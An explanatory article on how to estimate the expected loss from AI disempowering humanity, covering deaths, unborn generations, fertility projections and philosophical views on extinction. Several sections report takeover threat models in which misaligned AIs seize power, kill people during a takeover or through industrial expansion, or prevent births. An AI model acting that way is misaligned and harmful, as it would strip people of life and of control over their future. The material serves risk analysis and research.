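# Expected loss of future lives, children and creative works if AI disempowers humanity

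## What would be lost, and what an expected loss is

In debates about AI risk, *disempowerment* means that humanity permanently loses the ability to decide its own future. AI systems might seize control suddenly, or people might hand over one decision after another until they could no longer take any of them back. Some versions end in human extinction, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as something that can happen while people survive and even prosper, and distinguishes it from both extinction and an irreversible collapse of civilisation.

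A government deciding how fast to let AI develop, or a donor deciding what to fund, has to weigh the danger of AI disempowering humanity against benefits that people alive today could have instead. That requires an estimate of the loss, which depends heavily on what is counted.

### Five kinds of loss

Early death is the plainest loss. If an AI killed everyone now alive, about eight billion people would lose the years they had left.

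The loss would also include the lives of people who would never be born, from the children people would have had next year through every later generation for as long as the species would have lasted.

A third loss is to people already alive, many of whom want children or grandchildren. A thirty-year-old woman who hoped for a daughter and can no longer have one loses something even if she lives to ninety, whether or not never existing counts as a loss for the daughter.

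Creative works would also be lost. Existing paintings and manuscripts would decay with nobody to look after them, and the theorems and symphonies of later centuries would never appear. A future concertgoer's pleasure is already counted as part of the life that person would never live, so the symphony should be counted separately only if it has *final value*, meaning value for its own sake.

Last comes human control of the future, which people could lose with nobody dead and births continuing as before.

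These losses are listed separately because some can occur without others. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a book about nuclear war, the journalist Jonathan Schell imagined two catastrophes. In the first, a war kills billions, but a few million people survive on a habitable planet and may one day repopulate it, so the long future remains mostly open. In the second, a substance escapes into the environment and sterilises everyone but does no other harm. Nobody dies early, but everyone alive loses the hope of having a child, and no later generations are born. Schell thought the loss of those generations was in a sense even larger than the death of everyone on Earth.

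### Probability times loss

Nobody knows whether a catastrophe will happen, so the estimate has to allow for the chance that it won't. An *expected loss* is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, with the products added up:

expected loss = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + …

If there is a one in ten chance that AI kills all eight billion people and a nine in ten chance that it kills nobody, the expected loss is 0.1 × 8 billion, or 800 million deaths. This figure is an average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so it does not match the death toll in either one. It is useful for comparing a gamble with a certain outcome or with another gamble.

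The formula works with any value of L, but choosing that value takes judgement. Even for eight billion deaths, one has to decide, for instance, whether a death at eighty is as bad as a death at eight. For unlived lives, it is also an open question whether to count them at all. If they count for nothing, the expected loss stays at 800 million deaths, but any fixed positive value per life makes the total grow with the number of descendants humanity would have had.

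The expected value of the future can be calculated without deciding what makes it valuable. A review in The New York Review of Books does this in discussing *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's future. The reviewer calls the value of one century of civilisation V and assumes that it never changes. Each century is also assumed to carry a one in six risk of doom, which is Ord's figure for the present century from all causes. If the century of the disaster counts as a full one, the expected number of centuries is 1 + 5/6 + (5/6)² + …, which comes to 6, so the future is worth 6V. The reviewer suggests that V could be a century's net happiness, its cultural achievement, "or some such", and the calculation is the same whichever is chosen.

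The reviewer also dislikes an implication of this arithmetic, that the more people sacrifice for the future, the more they seem obliged to sacrifice. Permanently cutting the risk to one in twelve raises the value of the future to 12V, a gain of 6V. Cutting it again to one in twenty-four adds 12V more, so each halving of the risk looks twice as valuable as the one before.

Schell wrote that the stake in extinction is, humanly speaking, infinite, that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", and that a mere possibility of extinction is therefore morally the same as a certainty. The multiplication is right, but an infinite stake makes the expected-loss formula useless for choosing between policies. A one in ten risk and a one in a billion risk have the same expected loss, and halving either risk doesn't reduce it.

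Even with finite values, the size of the loss (L) usually affects the expected loss more than its probability (p) does. Ord gives a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe (extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) from AI over the next century, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 95%. The gap between these estimates changes the expected loss by a factor of about ten, while deciding whether unlived lives count can change it by a factor of many thousands.

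### Parfit's comparison of 99% and 100%

The best-known argument for counting future lives comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which difference is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war was "very much greater".

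Parfit ranks the step from a war that kills 99% of people to one that kills everyone as a greater loss than the step from peace to the 99% war. If only deaths counted, he would be wrong. With today's eight billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds 80 million. For his ranking to hold, whatever else is lost when the last 80 million people die must be worse than 7.84 billion deaths.

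Parfit's candidate was the rest of history. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began a few thousand years ago. Shrink that whole possible history to a single day and everything so far has taken a fraction of a second. The survivors of the 99% war could carry it on, and nobody could after the 100% war. (This assumes that the survivors recover. If they never did, most of the loss would already have happened at 99%.)

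Parfit expected support from two groups. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, would agree with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick that destroying mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime, because it would remove nearly all the happiness there could have been. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world. For them, extinction would be terrible because the highest achievements probably lie ahead. Parfit's example was secular ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. The appeal to ideal goods helps his case because it does not require the claim that an unborn person has been wronged or deprived of anything.

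Both groups have to assume that the future would be good on balance. Andreas Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, finds Parfit's treatment of that point brief and inconclusive. Parfit leaned towards thinking it would be, writing in 2011 that our descendants might make the future very good, but Mogensen replies that this falls well short of saying that they will. Parfit also admitted in 1984 that he had not found a satisfactory theory of how the number of people affects the value of an outcome, so his comparison ranks the two steps without measuring the size of either.

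### Going extinct and being extinct

Whether the last 1% matters so much depends on what one thinks of a world without people. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, writing in 2025 about a superintelligent AI that kills everyone, separates *going extinct*, the process of dying out, from *being extinct*, the condition that follows. The difference is roughly that between dying and being dead, and a person can dread one without dreading the other.

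Almost everyone agrees that going extinct is bad if it involves suffering or people dying early against their will. People disagree about whether being extinct is bad. If G is the badness of the process and B is the badness of the condition afterwards, the whole loss is G + B. Torres's three positions differ over B.

On an *equivalence view*, B is zero. If an AI killed everyone over the course of a week, that would be the worst catastrophe possible, because no other could have so many victims, but nothing after the last death would add to the loss. If the AI instead used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity died out over 120 years, an equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in that. A painless, instantaneous end is harder to judge on this view, because the verdict depends on whether death harms the person who dies. An equivalence theorist who agreed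 with followers of Epicurus that it doesn't would have little to object to, while one who disagreed would still count eight billion harms.

Torres leans towards an equivalence view but denies that this view makes extinction a minor matter. In an ordinary disaster, people can comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world. People who know that humanity is ending lose that comfort, and their dying may be worse than in any disaster that leaves survivors.

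On a *further-loss view*, B is positive and often much larger than G. Parfit and Schell both hold views of this kind. People who hold such views count different losses in B, such as lost happiness, art and science, projects that past generations began and nobody will finish, or the disappearance of the only beings known to act for moral reasons. They would regret human extinction even if it were slow and voluntary. Some also define "humanity" broadly enough to include AI systems that replaced us, so under their definition the killing of every *Homo sapiens* might not count as human extinction.

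*Pro-extinctionists* take B to be negative. They think a world without people would be better than one with them, though not necessarily good, because of the suffering in human lives or because of what people do to other animals and the natural world. Most would still condemn an AI that killed everyone, since G would be enormous. David Benatar, probably the best known of them, accepts extinction only through people choosing not to have children.

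The choice among these three positions greatly changes an estimate. Someone with an equivalence view can count only early deaths and suffering, and leave out descendants. None of the three settles how to judge a disempowerment that people survive, because that is not extinction.

### From nuclear weapons to AI

Nuclear weapons first led Schell and the astronomer Carl Sagan to count the unborn. Schell feared that a large war would destroy the ozone layer and with it the conditions for human life, and van Munster and Sylvest, in a reappraisal of his work, describe how he came to see extinction as a defining feature of the nuclear age. "Death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth," he wrote, and he thought the threat fell on everything people hold in common across generations, art and science included. Sagan came to the subject through the climate. He and four colleagues calculated that smoke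 from burning cities could darken and freeze the planet, and Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* recounts how he took the warning to the popular press in October 1983, two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) answered those who thought that killing everyone was only about ten times worse than killing several hundred million. Counting just the dead, he argued, hides most of the harm. He added the people who would never be born, some 500 trillion by his reckoning, and concluded that extinction raised the stakes a millionfold. (At that count an unlived life need weigh only about one 64,000th as much as a death for Parfit's ranking to hold.)

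The scientific case that nuclear war would cause human extinction has weakened. According to The New York Review of Books, the ozone theory has not held up, and Ord thinks nuclear winter probably wouldn't wipe out humanity. He puts the existential risk from nuclear war at one in a thousand over the next century. But the argument about the unborn applies to anything that could kill everyone, and writers soon applied it to computers. John Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, listed machines that replace humans entirely among the dangers, along with new diseases and nanotechnology. Three years later Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, included both machine intelligence and nuclear holocaust among the things that may decide whether humanity has a future. Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war, though he concedes that the case for it is the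 most speculative of any major risk in his book. AI also complicates the argument because, unlike a nuclear war, an AI takeover could leave machines ruling over people who are still alive. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for a separate argument wherever someone claims extinction, since even a worldwide disaster might not reach every scattered population.

### The steps of the estimate

An estimate of the expected loss, and a judgement about what to do with it, can proceed in this order:

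1. Specify the outcome: who dies, who survives, whether children are still born and who makes the decisions. Give each version a probability.
2. Count the people who would have lived and now never will.
3. Decide whether never living is a harm in the way that dying is.
4. Decide how much an unlived life counts, which may be nothing.
5. Add what living people lose when no generation follows them.
6. Judge the loss of art, discovery and unfinished work, leaving out any value already counted in people's lives.
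7. Decide whether the lives of AI successors, if there are any, offset part of the loss.
8. Multiply each total by its probability and add the results.
9. Weigh the sum against the longer lives that AI might give people alive now.
10. Weigh the cost of reducing the risk against the other good that the same money could do.

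## Specifying the outcome: who dies, who survives and whether children are still born

Disempowerment can happen with or without extinction, so "AI disempowers humanity" is too vague to quantify. Estimating the loss requires first separating the outcomes the phrase covers.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment". *Domination* is AI systems holding illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* is people losing the capacity to build a decent life, including the capacity to get food and shelter and form relationships. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity losing its influence over the course of civilisation. Most writing about AI takeover concerns disenfranchisement, which by itself implies nothing about deaths or births. Incapacitation is more closely connected to births, since people who can't get food or find a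 partner are unlikely to raise families. Bales adds that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and he considers the case for expecting such power speculative.

For estimating the loss, it is more useful to sort outcomes by who dies, whether births continue and who is in control:

| Outcome | Deaths | Later births | Who controls the future |
|---|---|---|---|
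| Extinction | Everyone alive, or no early deaths if births simply stop | None | No human |
| Mass death with survivors | Anything from hundreds of millions to nearly everyone | Possible, but from fewer parents | AI systems |
| Survival under AI control | Few or none | As many as the AI systems allow | AI systems |
| Gradual loss of influence | None from a seizure of power, perhaps many later | Continue at first, may dwindle | Markets and states that run mostly on AI |

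One outcome can turn into another, so each possible future should go in the row for its final outcome to avoid counting some losses twice. If an AI spared everyone but prevented all births, the last people would die in a little over a century, so that future belongs under extinction even though the AI killed nobody. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a species that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct, and that concluding it will become extinct requires further assumptions about biology and technology. Someone might find a way to restore fertility, for example.

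### How many people a takeover would kill

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research in 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs with goals their developers never intended, seized effectively all power. He guesses that about 50% of people then alive would die in expectation, and that extinction would be about 25% likely. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

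He counts it as death if someone is changed so drastically, without informed consent, that they would consider it as bad as dying. He defines extinction as everyone being dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it, which is long enough to include a world where the AIs kill nobody but stop all births.

Industrial growth accounts for the most deaths in Greenblatt's estimate. AIs with total power and no reason to keep people alive would probably go on building until they had made the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for materials. But he thinks sparing people would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very weak motive to keep people alive might therefore be enough. Training could produce such a motive, or someone else, such as aliens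 the AIs met later, might compensate them for sparing humans.

He puts the chance of at least a weak motive at about 85%, and the chance that a weak motive would fail anyway at about 20%. It could fail because the AIs were in a hurry, several of them were racing each other, or they never got round to such a tiny priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, or roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, he estimates about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Averaged over all cases, he expects industrial growth to kill about 30% of people.

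People could also die in the takeover itself, since killing many of them might make it more likely to succeed. Failed attempts along the way could kill many too. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. The AIs might also actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in their training. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction. Combining all the routes, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, so the expected share of people killed is about 50% overall.

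The argument assumes that an AI that cares slightly about people would spend a slight share of its resources on them. One commenter in the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* doubts this, because a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. A billionth of the galaxies within reach might still be a whole galaxy, and an AI could have something it would rather do with a galaxy than preserve the Earth. Greenblatt replies that he means a real willingness to make small sacrifices, which people have. Even fairly utilitarian people, he says, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Other commenters object that humans are a single example and that AIs develop under very different conditions. Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic during the exchange. He put the chance that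 AIs would care enough for their own reasons at about 35%, and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%.

Levin, another writer on AI risk, expects a takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone, and thinks killing about half of humanity is one of the least likely results. He argues that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight, so the AI would either lose or have a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and supply chains hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise very fast. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly work out how few resources it would need to spare people, because current systems that defy their users often seem to have slipped into a delusional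 or malicious persona.

He gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligent AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If AI takes over, he expects about 89% of people to die. That figure seems to assume that every takeover kills more than 1% of people. The first two outcomes add up to 37%, and if the second kills half of humanity on average, the expected share of people killed is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89%. If takeovers that spared nearly everyone made up another 10 percentage points, the share would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or about 70%. The airliner comparison is also weaker than it looks, because an AI, unlike a crash, could have a purpose and might stop once it had killed as many people as it found useful.

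Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect everyone to die. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue against the hope that a little caring would be enough. Even if an AI wanted free people to get what they want, they write, that would be one preference among millions, and the others would distort it. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to edit them, just as people who love nature might still edit out its more horrible parasites. Or it might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity.

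In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that an AI wouldn't kill humans if it enjoyed having them around more than it enjoyed whatever else it could make from the same matter. He notes that horses are still around, though they no longer have much economic use, because some people enjoy having them. But he thinks nobody knows how to build an AI that would feel that way about humans.

Much of this argues only that the future wouldn't be good, and people could still survive in such a future. Several of the futures that Yudkowsky and Soares describe have living people in them, such as a small world that an AI governs for ever by the values of the 2020s. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they write that they "mostly" expect superintelligence to kill us, but allow that it might keep records of people or occasionally run simulated copies. *The problem* (2025),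 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, argues more broadly that most states of the world that a superintelligence might try to bring about are incompatible with human life. That may be true, but training makes some goals far more likely than others, so the probability of extinction doesn't follow from the number of possible goals that would cause it.

Greenblatt thinks the difference between a takeover that would kill 25% of people and one that would kill 90% probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much, since humanity loses control of the long-term future either way. This makes sense for someone who cares mostly about that future. But for someone with an equivalence view, who counts only the deaths and suffering, the loss from deaths is 3.6 times as large at 90% as at 25%.

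### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control without any AI seizing it. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a series of modest improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state. These systems now depend on people, because firms need workers, governments need productive citizens, and ideas can spread only through people. As AI takes over these roles, the systems come under less pressure to serve people.

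David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, described the process on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In his account, employers stop hiring people because people are slower and less reliable than machines, and putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation comes to look reckless. He thinks Western governments have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries largely because freedom and private property were good for growth. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to educate or listen to them, and countries that kept people involved would be at a disadvantage against those that didn't.

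The AIs in this story can all be doing what their owners want. Duvenaud's small-scale example is online video. Viewers regret the hours they spend on clickbait, and its makers know that it is clickbait, but any maker who switches to something better loses the audience. Giving everyone involved a faithful AI assistant wouldn't change that incentive. Duvenaud still sees good AI advice as the main reason for hope, since it could help people notice the problem and act together. But people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, and a government may not let citizens use AIs that would help them organise against it.

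None of this has to reduce births at first, since people living on a state income might have more time for children than they do now. The danger comes later, when humans compete with machines for land and energy. Duvenaud imagines people arguing that the resources needed to keep one "legacy human" could run perhaps millions of simulated beings who seem more sympathetic and morally superior. (Whether the lives of such beings would make up for the loss is a separate question.) A society that thought this way would probably restrict births before acting against existing adults, because preventing births kills nobody and so may meet less resistance.

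Gradual loss could also end in mass death. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which robots gain legal rights and come to outnumber humans as consumers and voters. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines become more profitable than crops, so farming dwindles. Within a few years after farming is abandoned, most of the remaining people starve, though no one meant to kill them. The story is an illustration, and the paper assigns it no probability. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, partly because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is a moral failing.

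In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks that gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described because they leave out people's reactions. In the versions he examines, including that of Kulveit and his co-authors, every feedback loop makes things worse and society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies and changed how they developed. Expectations can also affect events. Fear of advanced AI could cause large political conflicts before the AI arrives, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can start the run that ruins it.

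If the objection is right, a quiet, uninterrupted decline is less likely, but the expected loss isn't necessarily smaller, because opposition could start a war instead of restoring human control. Duvenaud himself thinks people's control of the military and the state would probably weaken for a while before a coup or some other sudden loss of power.

### Whether survivors would have children

A takeover with billions of survivors could still end in extinction if they had no children. Most directly, the AIs could prevent births by sterilising people or keeping them apart. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an AI that separates people so that they can't kill each other, and separation that strict would also stop them from conceiving through sex. If an AI copied people's brains into a computer to save space, they might be unable to have children unless it also gave them a way to create new minds. Pollution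 or hunger could also reduce fertility without anyone intending it.

People might also choose to have fewer children. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates* cites birth control and television as technologies that lowered birth rates without coercion. It attributes more of birth control's effect to later and rarer marriages than to the prevention of unplanned pregnancies. It is difficult to separate the effect of one technology from everything else that changed after 1960, so these examples make a similar effect from AI plausible but don't indicate its size.

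Even a moderate fall in birth rates compounds over generations. If women had 1.4 children on average instead of the about 2.1 that keep a population steady, each generation would be about two-thirds the size of the one before. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, 8.2 billion people would become about 140 million. An estimate should include only the part of such a decline that AI causes, because birth rates were already falling. It also matters whether people chose the decline freely. Greenblatt doesn't count it as extinction if people who understand their situation and could have carried on decide to stop.

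Another possibility is that AIs keep a small human population. In one of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. How much of the future this preserves depends on how many people are kept and what future humanity would otherwise have had. If an AI maintained a population of one million for as long as humanity would have lasted, the species would survive, but there would be only about one birth for every 8,200 in a world that stayed at 8.2 billion people with similar lifespans. If it maintained all 8.2 billion, no births would be lost by that comparison. But if humanity would otherwise have settled other star systems, even 8.2 billion people would be a tiny fraction of the population it would have had. Yudkowsky and Soares take this last view, and would regard the loss of all but a millionth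 or a billionth of the universe as a tragedy even if some happy people lived on in a "terrarium".

### How likely these outcomes are

Published probabilities often refer to different events. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on such risks, gave their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question covers every cause, not only AI, and combines extinction with outcomes in which nobody dies. Respondents also understood it differently. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, while another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The respondents had already decided that these risks deserved their attention,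 so their answers are probably higher than those of a broader group would be.

Other estimates cover narrower events. In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, a colleague of Greenblatt's, put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about how many people a takeover would kill. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at upwards of 90% if governments don't respond aggressively in the near term. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier forecasting contest, experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding seven answers of zero, the middle 90% of their estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

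For an estimate of deaths from takeover, the relevant pair of numbers is the chance of a takeover and the share of people it would kill. Suppose the chance is 10% and the expected share is Greenblatt's 50%. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected loss is

0.10 × 0.50 × 8.2 billion = 410 million deaths.

With Levin's 89%, the total is about 730 million deaths. Keeping the 50% but using Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover gives about 1.4 billion. These totals exclude deaths from a gradual loss of influence, which would need a separate probability.

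The expected number of deaths is not enough to work out how many births would be lost. A 10% chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity gives 410 million expected deaths, and so does a 5% chance of one that kills everyone. But if the first takeover happens, 4.1 billion people survive and may have descendants, whereas after the second nobody is ever born again. Greenblatt's figures lie between these cases. With a 10% chance of takeover, they imply a 2.5% chance of extinction, which accounts for about half of the 410 million expected deaths.

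## Counting the people who would never be born

Demographers can estimate how many births human extinction would prevent up to 2100. After that, the count depends on how many children people would have wanted, how long humanity would have lasted and whether it would have spread beyond Earth. Published figures for the number of future lives range from a few billion to 10⁵⁸.

### Births up to 2100

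Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023), which they keep up to date, puts births in 2025 at 132 million and deaths at 63 million. The central projection in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* has world population growing from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2026) lists the UN's yearly figures, in which births rise from 132.5 million in 2026 to a high of 135.7 million around 2041, then fall to 110 million in 2100.

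If an AI killed everyone at the end of 2029, the births that would no longer happen from 2030 to 2100 would total 8.9 billion, based on the sum of the yearly figures. The people never born over those 71 years would slightly outnumber the 8.5 billion or so people killed. That period is a little shorter than today's global life expectancy of 73.3 years. An AI that killed nobody but stopped all births would prevent the same 8.9 billion births.

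Projections of this kind have a good record. Geruso and Spears note in *With a Whimper* that the UN's 1968 projection of world population in 2000 was off by 4.6%. It helps that every woman who will give birth before about 2040 is already alive. Births are still harder to predict than total population, because most of the people who will be alive over the next few decades have already been born.

The UN has also kept lowering its long-range population projections. In 2019, it projected that the population would reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). Its 2022 projections were the first to show a peak this century.

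Even the current projection may be too high. A population stays steady at about 2.1 children per woman, which is called *replacement fertility*. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) put the world rate at 2.24 and projected that it would fall below 2.1 around 2050. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity is probably below replacement already, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that they expect population to peak in 2056, about three decades before the UN's date. If they are right, extinction would prevent fewer than 8.9 billion births by 2100, though the disagreement matters much more for the centuries after that.

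### If fertility stays low

Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, followed the UN's projection for each country to 2100. After that, they moved each country's fertility up or down by 3% every five years until it reached a chosen long-run rate, and they let life expectancy rise to 100. At a long-run rate of 1.66 children per woman, the US rate in 2020, only about 26 billion more people would be born. About 120 billion people have been born so far, so about four-fifths of all human births would already have happened.

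It may seem odd that a future with no fixed end holds so few people, but a rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. Where few children die, about 2.05 births per woman are enough to replace a generation. At 1.66, each generation is therefore 1.66 ÷ 2.05, or about 0.81 times the size of the one before. Take a generation as 30 years and suppose that 3 billion people are born in the first 30 years after 2100. The births from then on come to

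3 billion × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 3 billion ÷ 0.19 ≈ 16 billion.

Adding the 9.3 billion births that the UN projects from 2027 to 2100 makes about 25 billion.

The total number of births isn't very sensitive to the exact fertility rate, provided it stays well below two. Geruso and Spears calculate that 23% of all human births would still be to come at 1.8 children per woman, and 14% at 1.0. Yearly births would fall below 10 million in 2660 at the higher rate and in 2270 at the lower one. Geruso and Spears worry that within a few centuries humanity could become small enough for a modest disaster to wipe it out, though they don't expect the decline itself to continue all the way to extinction.

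If fertility later recovered, the long-run population would depend heavily on when the recovery began. Spears and colleagues find that population would settle at about 8 billion if fertility started rising towards replacement in 2125, but at between 2 and 4 billion if the rise started in 2175. They stress that these are answers to "what if" questions, not predictions.

Other long projections vary just as widely. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes work by the demographer Samir KC, who took a set of population scenarios that climate researchers use and extended them to 2300. His central scenario, in which fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman, has 4.2 billion people in 2300. The others range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. The largest population is 16 times the smallest in 2300, but only 1.6 times the smallest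 in 2100.

Whether populations recover also affects how bad a takeover with survivors would be. Suppose an AI killed half of humanity, spread evenly across ages, and fertility then stayed at 1.66. Every later generation would be half as large, so about 13 billion future births would be lost, compared with 26 billion if humanity went extinct. If survivors instead rebuilt the population within a few centuries and kept it steady for a million years, nearly all the later births would still happen. Someone who expects permanent low fertility therefore has much less reason to consider extinction vastly worse than mass death, at least when counting births.

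### Whether low fertility would last

The historical evidence suggests that low fertility will persist. Among countries with reliable records of how many children women have over their whole lives, Geruso and Spears found 27 where the average has fallen below 1.9. It has not since risen above 2 in any of them. Governments have tried to raise it, but a later paper, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026), discusses how such policies can have large effects on a single year's births while barely changing the number of children women end up with. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a model to 236 countries since 1950 and found 219 country-specific trends pointing down and none levelling off.

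There is also no known mechanism that would pull the world average back to two children. Couples decide how many children to have without aiming for a particular world average. Still, 27 countries over a few decades are weak evidence about the next five centuries, especially because those countries went through many of the same changes at about the same time.

Geruso and Spears doubt the common objection that groups with large families, such as the Amish, will eventually make up most of the population. That would require their fertility to stay high and their children to stay in the group, but fertility is falling in these groups too, and many children don't keep their parents' customs. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds that each additional sibling is associated with about 4% more children. By that measure, someone from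 a family of six children would have about 17% more children than someone from a family of two. Raising an average of 1.66 children by 17% gives 1.94, which is still too few to keep the population from shrinking.

The programmer Jeff Kaufman makes a different argument in *Perpetually Declining Population?* (2023). Before reliable contraception, people who wanted sex had children whether or not they wanted them, so evolution only weakly favoured a desire for parenthood itself. With reliable contraception, that selection is stronger. If the desire is partly genetic, it should become more common within every group, even while other forces lower the group's average fertility. Kaufman says he isn't an expert and that the biological influence might turn out to be small. But the decline in Spears and colleagues' projections lasts ten or twenty generations, which gives selection time to produce a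 cumulative effect that a comparison of parents and children can't show.

Technology might also make children easier to have. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, doubts this because washing machines, disposable nappies, fertility treatment and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline. That is a fair point about past technology, but a future without an AI takeover would probably still contain very capable AI. That AI could take on most childcare or lengthen people's fertile years, but it could also give people more attractive things to do than raise children. The projections above don't show which effect would be larger.

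Population could still recover, and even a small chance of recovery greatly raises the expected number of future births. Spears and colleagues cite an estimate by the statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková of a 90% chance that fertility will be below replacement in 2300. Suppose the other 10% is the chance that population settles at 2 billion and stays there for a million years. If people live to 100, that is 2 billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries, or 20 trillion lives. A tenth of this is 2 trillion, nearly 80 times the 26 billion births in the low-fertility projection. So 26 billion could be close to the most likely number of future births but far below the average over all the possibilities.

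### From trillions to 10⁵⁸

Larger counts come from a simple multiplication:

future lives = lives per century × number of centuries.

Sagan reached 500 trillion by assuming a constant population, a lifespan of about 100 years and a ten-million-year future for humanity, which he took as typical for a successful species. He must have assumed a population of about 5 billion, since 5 billion lives per century for 100,000 centuries makes 500 trillion.

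*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) uses a larger population and a shorter period. It assumes 11 billion lives per century for a million years, or 10,000 centuries, which gives 110 trillion lives, rounded to "at least 100 trillion". The million years is based on the natural risk of extinction, which is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year given how long humans have existed, and on how long mammal species typically last, which is between one and ten million years. The 11 billion comes from the UN's 2019 population projection for 2100.

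Newberry considers 11 billion conservative because nearly all published estimates of how many people the Earth can support are above 4 billion, and some run to hundreds of billions or more. Thorstad objects that these estimates, which are based on food, energy and space, show how many people could live here, whereas demographers study how many children people will actually have. For most of history, food supply limited population, so the number of people who could live was close to the number who did, but this is no longer true.

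The philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives (ten thousand trillion) assumes a population of one billion on Earth for a billion years. The philosopher William MacAskill gets 5 × 10¹⁶ from 10 billion people over 500 million years. In *What We Owe the Future*, he draws future humanity as stick figures, each representing ten billion lives, and says he would need five million figures to show everyone. Geruso and Spears reply that he would need three under the low-fertility projection.

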